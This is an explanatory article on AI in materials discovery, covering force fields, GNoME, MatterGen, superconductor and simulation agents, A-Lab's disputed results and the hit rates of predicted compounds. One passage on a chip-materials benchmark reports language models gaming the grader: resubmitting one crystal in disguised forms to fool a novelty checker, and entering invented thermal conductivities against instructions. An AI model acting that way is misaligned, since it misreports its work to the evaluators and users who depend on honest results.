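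The result depends on which competing compounds researchers have included, and omitting one can only make a candidate look more stable than it is. If the atoms of A₃B had a better arrangement with an energy of −0.23 eV per atom, the candidate would lie below the old line and count as stable. But if somebody then found a compound A₂B at −0.36 eV per atom, a mixture of A₂B and A with the same composition as A₃B would have an energy of −0.27 eV per atom, and A₃B would be 0.04 eV per atom above the new hull.

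A crystal above the hull can still exist. Diamond has a slightly higher energy than graphite, but at room temperature its atoms can't get over the energy barrier between the two forms. Researchers therefore often keep candidates that are a little above the hull.

### Learned force fields

DFT is slow because it must solve for the electrons again every time the atoms move. A learned force field is a neural network that predicts a crystal's total energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' types and positions, without solving for the electrons. Researchers train it on crystals whose energies and forces they have already calculated with DFT.

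*FACTO* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural-network force field from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. In several rounds, the network combines information about each atom with information about its neighbours within a fixed distance. It then assigns each atom an energy and adds up these energies to get the total. It calculates the force on an atom from how much the total energy would change if the atom moved slightly.

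The speed advantage of a learned force field over DFT grows with the number of atoms. In a conventional DFT program, computing time rises roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so a simulation with ten times as many atoms takes about 1,000 times as long. With a learned force field, it takes about ten times as long, because each atom still has about the same number of neighbours. This makes it practical to simulate thousands of atoms in motion.

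Matbench Discovery is a widely used test of these models. According to *MatRIS* (2026), models must find the settled positions of the atoms in about 256,000 crystals and predict each crystal's formation energy, its energy relative to the pure elements. One score is the discovery acceleration factor, which *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) describes as the gain over brute-force search. For example, if 10% of the test crystals are stable and 80% of a model's picks are stable, the factor is 8. But the test uses DFT to determine which crystals count as stable, so the score measures how much computing a search saves, not how much sooner anyone gets a useful material.

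In a comparison of 46 models from late October 2026, Liu and colleagues, who developed FACTO, ranked its four versions at the top. They chose to add up each model's ranks on three scores, which cover crystal stability and heat conduction, the motion of atoms at realistic temperatures, and short-range forces between pairs of atoms. Prophet-OAME-MBD and EquiformerV3+DeNS-OAM did slightly better than FACTO on stability and heat conduction but came 26th and 24th overall. FACTO's largest version was also more than 15 times faster than either of them on a block of 1,000 silicon atoms. A laboratory that only wants to screen for stability might still prefer one of the other two.

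The low overall ranks show that a force field can be accurate for crystals at rest but unreliable once the atoms move. In a simulation, each predicted force determines where the atoms go next, so small errors can add up. Many force fields also predict forces that are too weak when atoms are far from their resting positions. Liu and colleagues report that their largest model nearly eliminates this problem on one benchmark. At best, a force field of this kind would match DFT, including its errors.

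### GNoME and what counts as a new material

GNoME, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2023, used neural networks to predict the stability of many candidate crystals. The researchers ran DFT calculations on the promising ones, added the results to the training data and repeated the process, a method known as active learning. Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) reports that GNoME could find crystals with five or six elements, although it was trained on crystals with at most four.

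*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the paper that introduced GNoME, reports that experiments had previously yielded about 20,000 crystals that calculations confirmed as stable, and that earlier computer searches had raised the total to 48,000. GNoME found 2.2 million structures below the hull as it stood at the time, but many of these also competed with each other, like A₂B and A₃B in the example. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), DeepMind counted 380,000 of them as stable. This still increased the number of crystals calculated to be stable about nine-fold.

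DeepMind called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", as quoted in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. The figure would measure how much AI sped up discovery only if the predicted crystals were as valuable as the ones people had found before.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri report scant evidence of predictions that are at once credible, novel and useful. They examined 250 entries in a small GNoME database and ten random entries from the main one, which has 384,870. For each of the ten, they found a similar structure in a database of known crystals.

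Their main explanation is that GNoME treats slightly rearranged versions of known crystals as new. One of its predictions, TbSmSeO₂, contains terbium and samarium, whose ions have the same charge and almost the same size. The prediction places each metal in its own positions in the crystal, but the two would almost certainly mix at random, giving the crystal the same structure as the known compound La₂SeO₂.

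DFT searches miss this because they usually calculate energies at absolute zero, where the arrangement with the lowest energy is always the most stable. At higher temperatures, entropy favours disorder, because there are far more ways to mix atoms than to order them. If two elements share a set of positions equally, mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per position, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this is 0.076 eV. Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are in such positions, so the reduction is about 0.03 eV per atom. The ordered crystal would be more stable only if its energy were lower by more than that, which is unlikely for two such similar metals.

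The same problem seems to affect much of the database. Separating similar elements usually makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's main database make up about 34% of its entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common symmetry types lacks such a centre, and it accounts for 1% of structures.

Cheetham and Seshadri also counted 41,667 entries, or 11%, that contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. Few of these compounds could ever have an industrial use. They would call a compound a material only once it has shown a useful function, so they regard GNoME's output as a list of proposed compounds.

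The critique does not rule out real discoveries. Ten crystals are a small sample. Even if a quarter of the database had no known counterpart, ten random picks would miss all of those about 6% of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri expect that some entries are strikingly new, and they found the predicted compositions credible overall. Researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals by the time of the announcement, according to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*. Cheetham and Seshadri also point out that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds that were already known. A longer list of compounds could therefore be valuable even if nobody yet knows how to use them.

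### Generating crystals with a wanted property

GNoME produces candidates first, and others then look for uses for them. Microsoft's MatterGen instead generates crystals with a property the user specifies. It is a diffusion model, like many image generators. During training, the researchers add random noise to known crystals, and the network learns to remove it. To propose a new crystal, MatterGen starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. The supplement to *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025) describes how it does this for the types of atoms, their positions and the shape of the repeating cell.

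*How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery* (Khan, 2026) reports that Microsoft trained MatterGen, a generative model, on about 608,000 stable structures. The materials it proposed were more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those from earlier generative models. Users can request materials with a certain stiffness, magnetic density or band gap, which is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current.

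To test MatterGen, the team asked it for a crystal with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals and made one of its proposals, TaCr₂O₆. They measured 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target. In the sample, tantalum and chromium atoms shared positions in the crystal, although MatterGen had predicted separate ones.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound was not new. Chemists had described a tantalum chromium oxide with the same disordered structure in 1971, and it was in MatterGen's training data. The 1971 compound has a slightly different ratio of the two metals and a bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals, which is closer to the target. Juelsholt also reanalysed Microsoft's X-ray data and concluded that the sample was even closer to the known compound than its makers had thought. Microsoft's analysis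 had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible.

Juelsholt admits that the new analysis could also be wrong, because Microsoft did not describe the instrument in enough detail. Nobody had reported the composition TaCr₂O₆ before, so whether it is new depends on whether a different mixing ratio counts as a different material. Juelsholt thinks it should count only if the ratio matters for some property, and here the known compound was stiffer. Juelsholt found no earlier reports of MatterGen's other published predictions, except for some iron-based oxides that its developers had already flagged as probably disordered.

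The larger problem is the time it takes to check predictions. Juelsholt thinks a person has to inspect each one, which would make inspection the bottleneck. At ten minutes per crystal, inspecting GNoME's 380,000 stable structures would take one person more than 30 working years. Software could do some of the checking. Cheetham and Seshadri suggest building in the knowledge that certain elements, such as the rare earths, are chemically very similar, which would remove many false discoveries automatically.

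### An agent that searches for superconductors

ElementsClaw, the superconductor agent, combines learned models with a language model to choose which crystals to make. Li, Rong and colleagues trained a network on 125 million atomic structures and adapted it to several tasks, including predicting stability and the critical temperature below which a material superconducts (*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, 2026). The agent runs these models, and the language model searches the literature for evidence that someone has already tested a candidate.

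The agent first screened about 72,000 crystals from existing databases and found 1,524 with a predicted critical temperature above 4 kelvin, or 4 degrees above absolute zero. The literature search and a manual check identified 158 of these as known superconductors and 385 as known not to be superconductors. The agent used both groups to train a classifier. Later it screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of graphics processor time, or about 24 crystals per second, and selected 68,000 as likely superconductors. At one hour per crystal, the same screening would take a single machine 274 years.

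Li and colleagues made eight compounds to test the agent's predictions:

| Compound | Source of the candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | The 68,000 selected crystals | Superconducts below 6.5 K |
| HfZrRe₄, HfZr₃Re₈, Hf₃ZrRe₈ | Generated by the agent | Superconduct below 5.7 to 5.9 K |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | GNoME, with a different structure | Superconducts below 3.5 K |
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | Existing database | Superconducts below about 2.5 K |
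| Zr₂VRe₃ | Existing database | No bulk superconductivity |
| HfZrRe | Predicted to be unstable | Separated into several substances |

Six of the seven predicted superconductors superconducted, and the one compound the agent had rejected as unstable decomposed. That compound was more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, while the generated candidates had to be within 0.05 eV. The result for Zr₄VRe₇ also supports Cheetham and Seshadri's complaint about symmetry, because the real crystal was more symmetrical than the structure GNoME predicted.

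But this success rate is weak evidence about the 68,000 candidates, because the team made only one crystal from that list, and all seven predicted superconductors contain a lot of rhenium along with zirconium or hafnium, a family in which several superconductors were already known. Among crystals that the literature had already shown to be superconductors or not, 72% of those with a predicted critical temperature above 15 K were superconductors, compared with 16% of those with the lowest predictions. The predictions are therefore more useful for ranking candidates than for counting new superconductors.

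The compounds also don't improve on existing superconductors. Zr₃ScRe₈ had a predicted critical temperature above 9 K, but its actual critical temperature was only 6.5 K. Niobium-titanium, the usual material for the wire in hospital scanners, superconducts below about 9 K.

### Agents that run simulations

Other agents take over setting up a simulation, which usually involves several specialised programs. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (August 2026) announced a system for molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move over time. *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations* (Vriza, Kornu and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. A user describes the task in ordinary language, and an administrator agent divides it among the others. One builds the crystal and another looks for a suitable force field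 online. Others write the input files, send the job to a computing cluster and analyse the results.

To estimate a melting point, for example, the agents hold half of a simulated crystal still and melt the other half. They check an image to see whether this worked, then heat the whole sample until no solid is left. If a run crashes, a reviewer agent reads the error messages and helps correct the input until the simulation runs.

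Vriza and colleagues report strong agreement between the agents' results and a human expert's. However, the expert used the same starting structures and force fields as the agents. Vriza and colleagues note that the choice of force field affects the results most, so the comparison did not test the agents' most important decision. It also measured the agents' accuracy, not how much they help researchers. The clearest benefit may be for people who could not otherwise have run these simulations, since Argonne National Laboratory's *AI agents assisted end-to-end materials simulations* emphasises help for novices.

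A simulation can also run without errors and still be wrong. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 molecular dynamics problems and compared their answers with experts' simulations. Weaker models often failed early because of syntax errors, while stronger models completed more simulations but got the physics wrong. This may be worse for a user, because a wrong number is harder to notice than a crash. The study dates from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

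Developers try to prevent such mistakes by limiting what the language model does. In *El Agente Potente* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026), the model only plans standard tasks and chooses the tools for them, while conventional programs do the calculations and check the results. A separate coding agent handles unusual requests. *ChatAtom* (2026) gives the language models more freedom to write simulation scripts, which other agents then review. Experts in the Guangming Daily article on AI and new materials compare a good AI in materials science to a new doctoral student, who can read papers and propose a plausible plan but cannot yet judge which odd result is worth pursuing.

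### What the calculations leave out

As well as causing disorder, heat may change the structure of a crystal that is stable at absolute zero, or melt it, below the temperature at which people want to use it. Learned force fields can simulate hot materials, but only for very short times. A typical simulation advances by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step, so a nanosecond takes a million steps. Simulating a ceramic being fired in a furnace for eight hours would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ steps, which is more than any computer can run.

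Real crystals also have defects, such as missing atoms, impurities and boundaries between grains. These often determine whether a material is useful. Silicon chips work because manufacturers add tiny amounts of other elements, sometimes less than one atom per million. Large searches usually model a perfect crystal with a small repeating cell, which can't represent such a rare impurity. Learned force fields can handle much larger cells, but they need training data that include defects.

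Some errors come from DFT itself. Its common approximations underestimate band gaps, often by a third or more, so a search for solar-cell materials can select the wrong candidates. These approximations are also unreliable when electrons interact strongly, as in the copper-based and iron-based superconductors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ElementsClaw is therefore poorly suited to these families, which include the superconductors with the highest critical temperatures at normal pressure. They also think Zr₂VRe₃ failed because its vanadium atoms are magnetic, an effect that their DFT training data did not explicitly capture.

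More calculations of the same kind would not correct these errors. Researchers need more accurate methods, which take much more computing time, or measurements from real samples, which are scarce. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that materials science has too little data, and synthesis is too complex, for AI to succeed without deep chemical knowledge. Faster computing could still help by letting researchers use better methods on more crystals. Juelsholt, for example, expects machine learning to reduce the computation needed to model disorder.

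The speed of the whole search depends more on the share of candidates that work in the laboratory than on the length of the list. If 1% of candidates work, a team has to make 100 on average to find a good one, whether it chooses from ten thousand or ten million. If better predictions raise the share to 5%, the average falls to 20.

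## Making and testing predicted materials

A computer can screen millions of crystals in little more than a day, but someone still has to make the promising ones. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in inorganic chemistry, contrasts millions of predicted structures with the several hundred that researchers had made. In *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026) call synthesis the primary bottleneck in materials discovery.

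### Why a stable crystal can be hard to make

Chemists make many inorganic crystals by mixing powders of simpler compounds, called precursors, and heating them for hours or days. Atoms move between the grains and gradually form new crystals. The convex hull shows whether the target would be stable at equilibrium, but not which other compounds form during the reaction.

Barium titanate, a well-known ceramic, is an example. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) calculates that barium oxide and titanium dioxide release 0.262 eV per atom when they combine to form it, which gives them a strong drive to react. Manufacturers usually start from barium carbonate, which gives off carbon dioxide when heated and leaves barium oxide. But barium oxide also reacts with barium titanate that has already formed, to make a different compound, Ba₂TiO₄. The Ba₂TiO₄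 must then react with the remaining titanium dioxide before the product is pure.

Competing products can make one target much harder to make than another that is equally stable. Schlesinger and colleagues compare LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃, which both lie about 0.03 eV per atom above the hull. The precursors of LaNb₃O₉ would release 0.115 eV per atom more by forming a competing compound, LaNbO₄, than by forming the target. For LaGaO₃ the difference is 0.057 eV per atom. LaNb₃O₉ also reacts more readily with leftover precursors. Chemists have made both compounds, but LaGaO₃ is the easier target.

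Atoms barely move if the furnace is too cool, but if it is too hot, a precursor may evaporate, the product may melt, or similar atoms may mix at random. An AI agent built by Pires and colleagues dropped a solar-cell candidate, SrSnS₂, because of the risk of random mixing. Its best synthesis route releases only 0.006 eV per atom, and in a hot furnace the entropy of mixing strontium with tin would outweigh that, so the product would probably be a disordered alloy.

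Software can help choose precursors. Pires and colleagues calculated how every pair of the 193,416 stable compounds in their database would react. For barium titanate, 688,006 pairs would put all their barium and titanium into the product, but only 284 of these would leave a by-product that a laboratory can remove, such as a gas or a salt that washes out. However, ranking routes by the energy they release did worse than chance at identifying the precursors chemists use, because the reactions that release the most energy involve substances that nobody handles in air. The team therefore uses a language model with access to the literature to judge the routes.

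Other researchers train models to predict directly whether a crystal can be made. The training data contain many successes but few failures, since a compound missing from the literature may just be untried. Schlesinger and colleagues tested four such models on 2,673 crystals from a generative model. About 60% of the crystals were more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, and about 60% of the rest had no recipe that sufficiently favoured the target over its competitors. That leaves roughly 16% with a good chance of being made. The four models generally predicted too many successes. The two thresholds come from past syntheses and are not strict limits, so chemists could probably make some of the rejected crystals.

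### One loop of a self-driving laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, robots run experiments and software uses the results to choose the next one. A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders this way, as Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

For each target, a machine-learning model proposes up to five recipes based on published recipes for similar compounds, and a second model suggests a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the precursors, and an arm loads them into one of four furnaces. After four hours at the chosen temperature, the samples cool, and another arm takes them to a station that grinds them and measures how they scatter X-rays. Each crystal structure scatters X-rays most strongly at particular angles, so software can compare the measured pattern with calculated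 ones to estimate how much of each compound the powder contains.

If the target makes up no more than half of the powder, an algorithm searches for a better recipe. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first recipe formed two intermediate compounds that would release only 0.008 eV per atom when they reacted to form the target. The algorithm found precursors that formed a different intermediate, which raised the energy released in the last step to 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. The algorithm also records which pairs of compounds have reacted and what they produced. When a new recipe leads to a mixture already on record, A-Lab does not need to try that recipe at higher temperatures, which can cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%.

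A-Lab's algorithm depends on knowledge of chemical reactions. The most widely used method is Bayesian optimisation, according to *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025). Bayesian optimisation needs only adjustable settings and a result to measure. A statistical model predicts the result at each untested setting and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The software then picks an experiment with a high predicted result, high uncertainty, or preferably some of both.

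Suppose a laboratory wants to find the furnace temperature that gives the highest yield of a new ceramic. It has measured yields of 30% at 800 °C and 60% at 1,000 °C, and has five temperatures left to choose from. The model starts by assuming that yields are around 40%, give or take 20 points, and that nearby temperatures give similar yields.

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Sum |
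|---|---|---|---|
| 900 °C | 45% | 12 | 57 |
| 950 °C | 55% | 8 | 63 |
| 1,050 °C | 59% | 9 | 68 |
| 1,100 °C | 53% | 16 | 69 |
| 1,200 °C | 43% | 20 | 63 |

A cautious researcher would try 1,050 °C, which has the highest predicted yield. One who only wanted to reduce uncertainty would try 1,200 °C. A simple rule is to add the uncertainty to the predicted yield and try the temperature with the highest sum. Here that is 1,100 °C, where a good result is fairly likely and the measurement would be informative. If the yield there is 50%, the best temperature is probably lower. The model recalculates its predictions, and 950 °C now has the highest sum, at 63, so the robots try that next.

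Bayesian optimisation is more useful for experiments with many settings than for those with one, where a person could do as well by looking at a graph. Testing every combination of ten values for each of six settings would take a million experiments. The standard method needs a procedure that runs the same way every time, so researchers often have to simplify an experiment to fit it. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation* describes an extension that uses measurements taken partway through a procedure, so a laboratory could, for example, abandon a cracked sample before a long test.

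### The dispute over A-Lab

In November 2023, A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from a public database, and the team had cross-checked them against predictions from Google DeepMind, the developer of GNoME. A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day (Chemistry World, 2024). If the compounds were new, robots like A-Lab's could add hundreds of them a year.

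Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned the analysis. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which Palgrave co-wrote, re-examined all 43 claimed products (the original 41 and two more obtained with human help) and concluded that none was new.

They found two main problems. One was that the software had fitted the X-ray patterns badly. A-Lab had automated Rietveld refinement, a standard method of adjusting a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. In many cases, known compounds or mixtures of them explained the measured pattern better than the target did.

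The other problem was disorder, as in the TbSmSeO₂ that GNoME had predicted. About two thirds of the products were probably already known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. An ordered crystal usually has additional peaks in its X-ray pattern. Without those peaks, the simpler explanation is that the elements have mixed. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that A-Lab had made several variants of the same compound and mistaken them for different compounds. Latturner still thought the approach deserved a high-level publication.

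Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that in his view confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do alone.

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said that "new" was supposed to mean new to A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data, and reanalysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36, and the results for the other four were inconclusive, so the official result is now 36 of 57. They also clarified that partly disordered versions of a target count as successes.

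The correction supports the claim that A-Lab can plan and carry out syntheses by itself, but it does not show that any of the compounds was new to science. The 17 days show how fast the robots worked, but not how long chemists would have needed for the same targets.

A-Lab's record of individual recipes is useful regardless of the dispute. A-Lab eventually made 36 of its targets (63%), but only 30% of its 353 recipes produced their target. Initial recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36, and the algorithm that chose later recipes added the other six.

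Seventeen targets failed. In 11 cases the reaction was too slow. One precursor evaporated, one product became a glass instead of a crystal, and calculations had placed one target above the hull. For the other three, the calculations were probably wrong. People obtained two more targets by regrinding some of the samples and heating them to higher temperatures, which are routine laboratory steps that A-Lab's software could not yet select.

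### How often predicted compounds form

In a stricter test in November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*) tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together in an electric arc, then heated some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week to give the atoms time to settle into order.

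Eight of the 34 formed a crystal with the predicted structure or another ordered structure of the same composition. Three of the eight had already been reported, although the researchers had tried to exclude known compounds. One database had labelled one of the three "theoretical". Only three compounds, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were ordered, matched the prediction and had not been reported at all. Ten other targets formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal, 11 separated into several substances, one formed another kind of mixed crystal, and four gave unclear results. For three of the ten disordered crystals, the X-ray data could not rule out that the atoms were ordered.

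Di Gianluca and colleagues also review earlier tests, whose success rates vary widely. Gautier and colleagues searched one well-understood chemical family and succeeded with nearly every target. Narayan and colleagues looked for new sulfides and selenides and found none. Prein and colleagues made seven targets from a database, six of which were already known.

| Test | Targets | Formed | What counted |
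|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | New and ordered as predicted |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | Any of the predicted compounds |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | Six were already known |
| Szymanski and colleagues (A-Lab) | 57 | 36 | Disordered versions included |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | Ordered, with three completely new |

The tests used different kinds of compounds and methods, so the table does not rank the teams, but it does suggest that choosing targets well matters a great deal. Gautier and colleagues chose compounds with a large margin of stability. Six of their products lay at least 0.13 eV per atom below the rest of the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight successes in the 2026 test.

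Small stability margins are unreliable, partly because the databases give different values for the same material. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 are stable in one and unstable in another. For two targets, the values differ by about 0.1 eV per atom.

Di Gianluca and colleagues found three filters that would have helped. The first is a neural network that uses a compound's formula to estimate how likely its atoms are to mix. The second requires the compound to lie below the hull in one particular database. The third is a simulation that checks whether the atoms would return to their places after a small push (dynamic stability). Eight of the 11 targets that passed all three filters formed, and none of the other 23 did.

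The success rate would therefore have been 73% instead of 24%. However, the researchers identified this combination after seeing the results, and with so few targets a rule can fit by luck, so it needs to be tested on new compounds. The filters take little compute because they require no new DFT calculations.

### Measured gains and announcements

In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed how much it helps to let software choose the experiments. They divided the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a given result by the number the software needs. The median ratio was 6, and it tended to be higher when there were more settings to adjust.

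Suppose a laboratory chooses experiments at random and is looking for a result in the top 1%. It needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. With a ratio of 6, it would need about 12. This reduction applies only to the search, so if experiments take up 60% of a project, needing a sixth as many would make the whole project twice as fast (1/(0.4 + 0.6/6) = 2).

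The figure also needs some caution because the most common reference was random search, a low standard given that an experienced chemist would seldom choose at random. Only about 40% of the 111 papers reviewed had measured a gain at all. Most of the comparisons replayed tables of old experiments. Fewer teams ran both strategies in a real laboratory, which is the best test. Liu and colleagues did so when they used Bayesian optimisation to make films for perovskite solar cells. Within 85 sets of conditions, it found four times as many good films as a strategy that spread its experiments evenly.

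Other recent results show that robots can do a lot of work, but measuring a speed-up would also require knowing how long people would have taken to get equally good results. MIT News reports that CRESt, a system at MIT, explored more than 900 chemistries in 3,500 electrochemical tests and found a new fuel-cell catalyst. StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026) describes an autonomous laboratory that made the discovery in that time. Khan describes a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days, and a company, Dunia Innovations, that says it raised the capacitance of a supercapacitor by 45% after more than 2,500 tests.

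The University of Nottingham's new laboratory is at an earlier stage. Its two robotic arms dispense liquids, load a furnace and retrieve the samples, according to *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026). Software selected candidates for heat-shielding coatings based on earlier results, and the team prepared some of them. The laboratory's main achievement so far is connecting these steps reliably. The article reports no measured gain in speed.

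Some of the best-known projects have announced goals but no such measurements. Periodic Labs, whose founders include the leader of the GNoME work, plans autonomous laboratories that mix and heat powders, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, an investor's profile, says the company is aiming for a high-temperature superconductor. Lila Sciences told Latitude Media that it wants to replace the scarce metal iridium in catalysts for making hydrogen. It also says that three of its proposals have won first-phase awards under the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science.

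The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to AZoM's *SLAC’S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026). Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory hope that autonomous laboratories can speed up discovery by tens to hundreds of times. But Ian Foster, who co-leads that work, says it is still in its early stages, according to AZoM's *Smart Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material* (2026). These statements are not evidence that any speed-up has already happened.

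### Five hundred candidates and one plausible recipe

Robots need recipes to make the materials that AI proposes. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, from August 2026, tested whether language models can provide both the materials and the recipes. Seven models searched for electrically insulating materials that conduct heat well. Chipmakers would like such materials for stacking memory and processors on top of each other, because today's insulators trap the heat.

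In simulation, a candidate needed a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin, a dielectric constant below 10 (so that it stores little charge), enough stiffness, and dynamic stability. All seven models found such candidates, averaging from 1.3 per run for GPT-5.6 Luna to 4.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Together they produced more than 500 that the company considers previously unknown. Dynamic stability is a modest requirement, because a crystal can be dynamically stable and still lie above the convex hull.

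The models also had to explain how to make each candidate as a thin film, including the deposition method, precursors and reaction conditions. Thin-film experts wrote the marking criteria and checked how a language model applied them. The language model marked only one recipe as something a reviewer would consider plausible enough to attempt. The company gives a breakdown for the four models below.

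| Model | Candidates per run | Reviewer would not attempt | Possible but unlikely to succeed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 81% | 18% | 1% (one recipe) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The most common fault was that the recipe had no reasonable way to form the desired crystal structure. Some recipes would have been dangerous to try.

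Some models also found ways around the rules. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times. It described the crystal using larger and larger repeating blocks, each made of more copies of the original, and the novelty checker did not detect that they were the same material. Claude Opus 5 did this ten times in one run. In another run, Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with an invented thermal conductivity, although it had been told to use values from a simulation and warned that the grader would recalculate them. OpenAI's models did less of this.

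Discovered Materials is a start-up that searches for chip materials. EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026) reports on its funding. The company may benefit from showing that AI can find candidates and that making them is a hard problem worth paying someone to solve. The benchmark also gives no score for human experts who write recipes for the same 500 candidates. If the candidates are nearly impossible to make, even a very good chemist would score badly, and the models' main weakness would be their choice of materials. Models released since the test may do better. The company is now trying to make the material with the plausible recipe, and the result will be more informative than the grade.

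### Tests per year and the hit rate

A simple formula limits how many materials a laboratory can confirm:

confirmed materials per year = tests per year × hit rate

A laboratory that runs 500 tests a year with a hit rate of 1% confirms 5 materials a year on average, whether AI has proposed a thousand or a million candidates. Doubling the hit rate raises the average to 10, and doubling the number of tests as well raises it to 20.

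The hit rate depends on whether a hit means any ordered crystal or only a new compound. In the experiment by Di Gianluca and colleagues, 24% of the targets formed an ordered crystal, but only 9% were completely new compounds. At these rates, 500 tests a year would produce about 118 ordered crystals, including 44 new compounds. If one in ten of the new compounds had a useful property, which is an illustrative guess, the laboratory would find about four useful materials a year.

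Robots mainly increase the number of tests, but running more tests can lower the share that succeed. A-Lab heated its samples for only four hours, and some targets needed more heat and regrinding. But a furnace that anneals each batch for a week can run only 52 batches a year.

Errors in interpretation matter most when real hits are rare. Suppose 1% of 500 samples contain the desired material, and the software wrongly accepts 5% of the others. It will report about 30 successes, of which only 5 are real. A chemist then has to check all 30, which uses up time the robots were supposed to save. Better automatic analysis would therefore let a team confirm more materials, even if the robots worked no faster.

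Choosing targets better could help even more. If the three filters from the 2026 test worked as well on new targets, a laboratory that had not been using them could make about three times as many predicted crystals with the same furnaces and staff.

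## From a laboratory sample to a material in use

A laboratory that confirms a useful new compound may have only a few grams of it. A manufacturer needs tonnes, all with the same properties, and has to know how the material will behave after years of use. In well-documented cases, meeting these requirements took several times as long as designing the material.

### From grams to tonnes

The team first has to make the material again. A good sample may owe its properties to an impurity or to one particular furnace, so the team makes more batches, preferably in a second laboratory too. Then it has to make kilograms, and larger batches behave differently. A layer of powder ten times as thick takes about 100 times as long to heat through, because the time rises with the square of the thickness. The centre and the edge may then turn into different compounds, in which case the team needs a new heating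 schedule or a new process. Meanwhile, engineers design the part and test how it ages. After that, customers or regulators certify it, and somebody has to adapt a plant or build one.

Spurgeon, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Born-Qualified*, describe problems that often appear only when a material moves from the laboratory into use. The equipment that made the sample may have no industrial counterpart. A process that is cheap for milligrams may, for tonnes, be too expensive or need a large share of the world's supply of some element. A material that works well alone may not survive being built into a chip with other layers. They judge that researchers can now discover energy materials 10 to 100 times faster than before, but that the time from laboratory to market has not fallen in proportion.

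The lithium-sulfur battery is one example. In the 2000s, sulfur seemed to offer 5 to 10 times the capacity of lithium-ion batteries, and it is cheap. But researchers mostly tested small coin cells for 50 to 200 charging cycles. Sulfur compounds move between the electrodes and reduce the capacity, and this loss accelerates after about 100 cycles. A working battery also needs carbon, binders and metal foils, which add weight. The real improvement is about double, and few products use these batteries. Finding the material faster would not have solved the capacity loss or the added weight.

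### A steel and a glass

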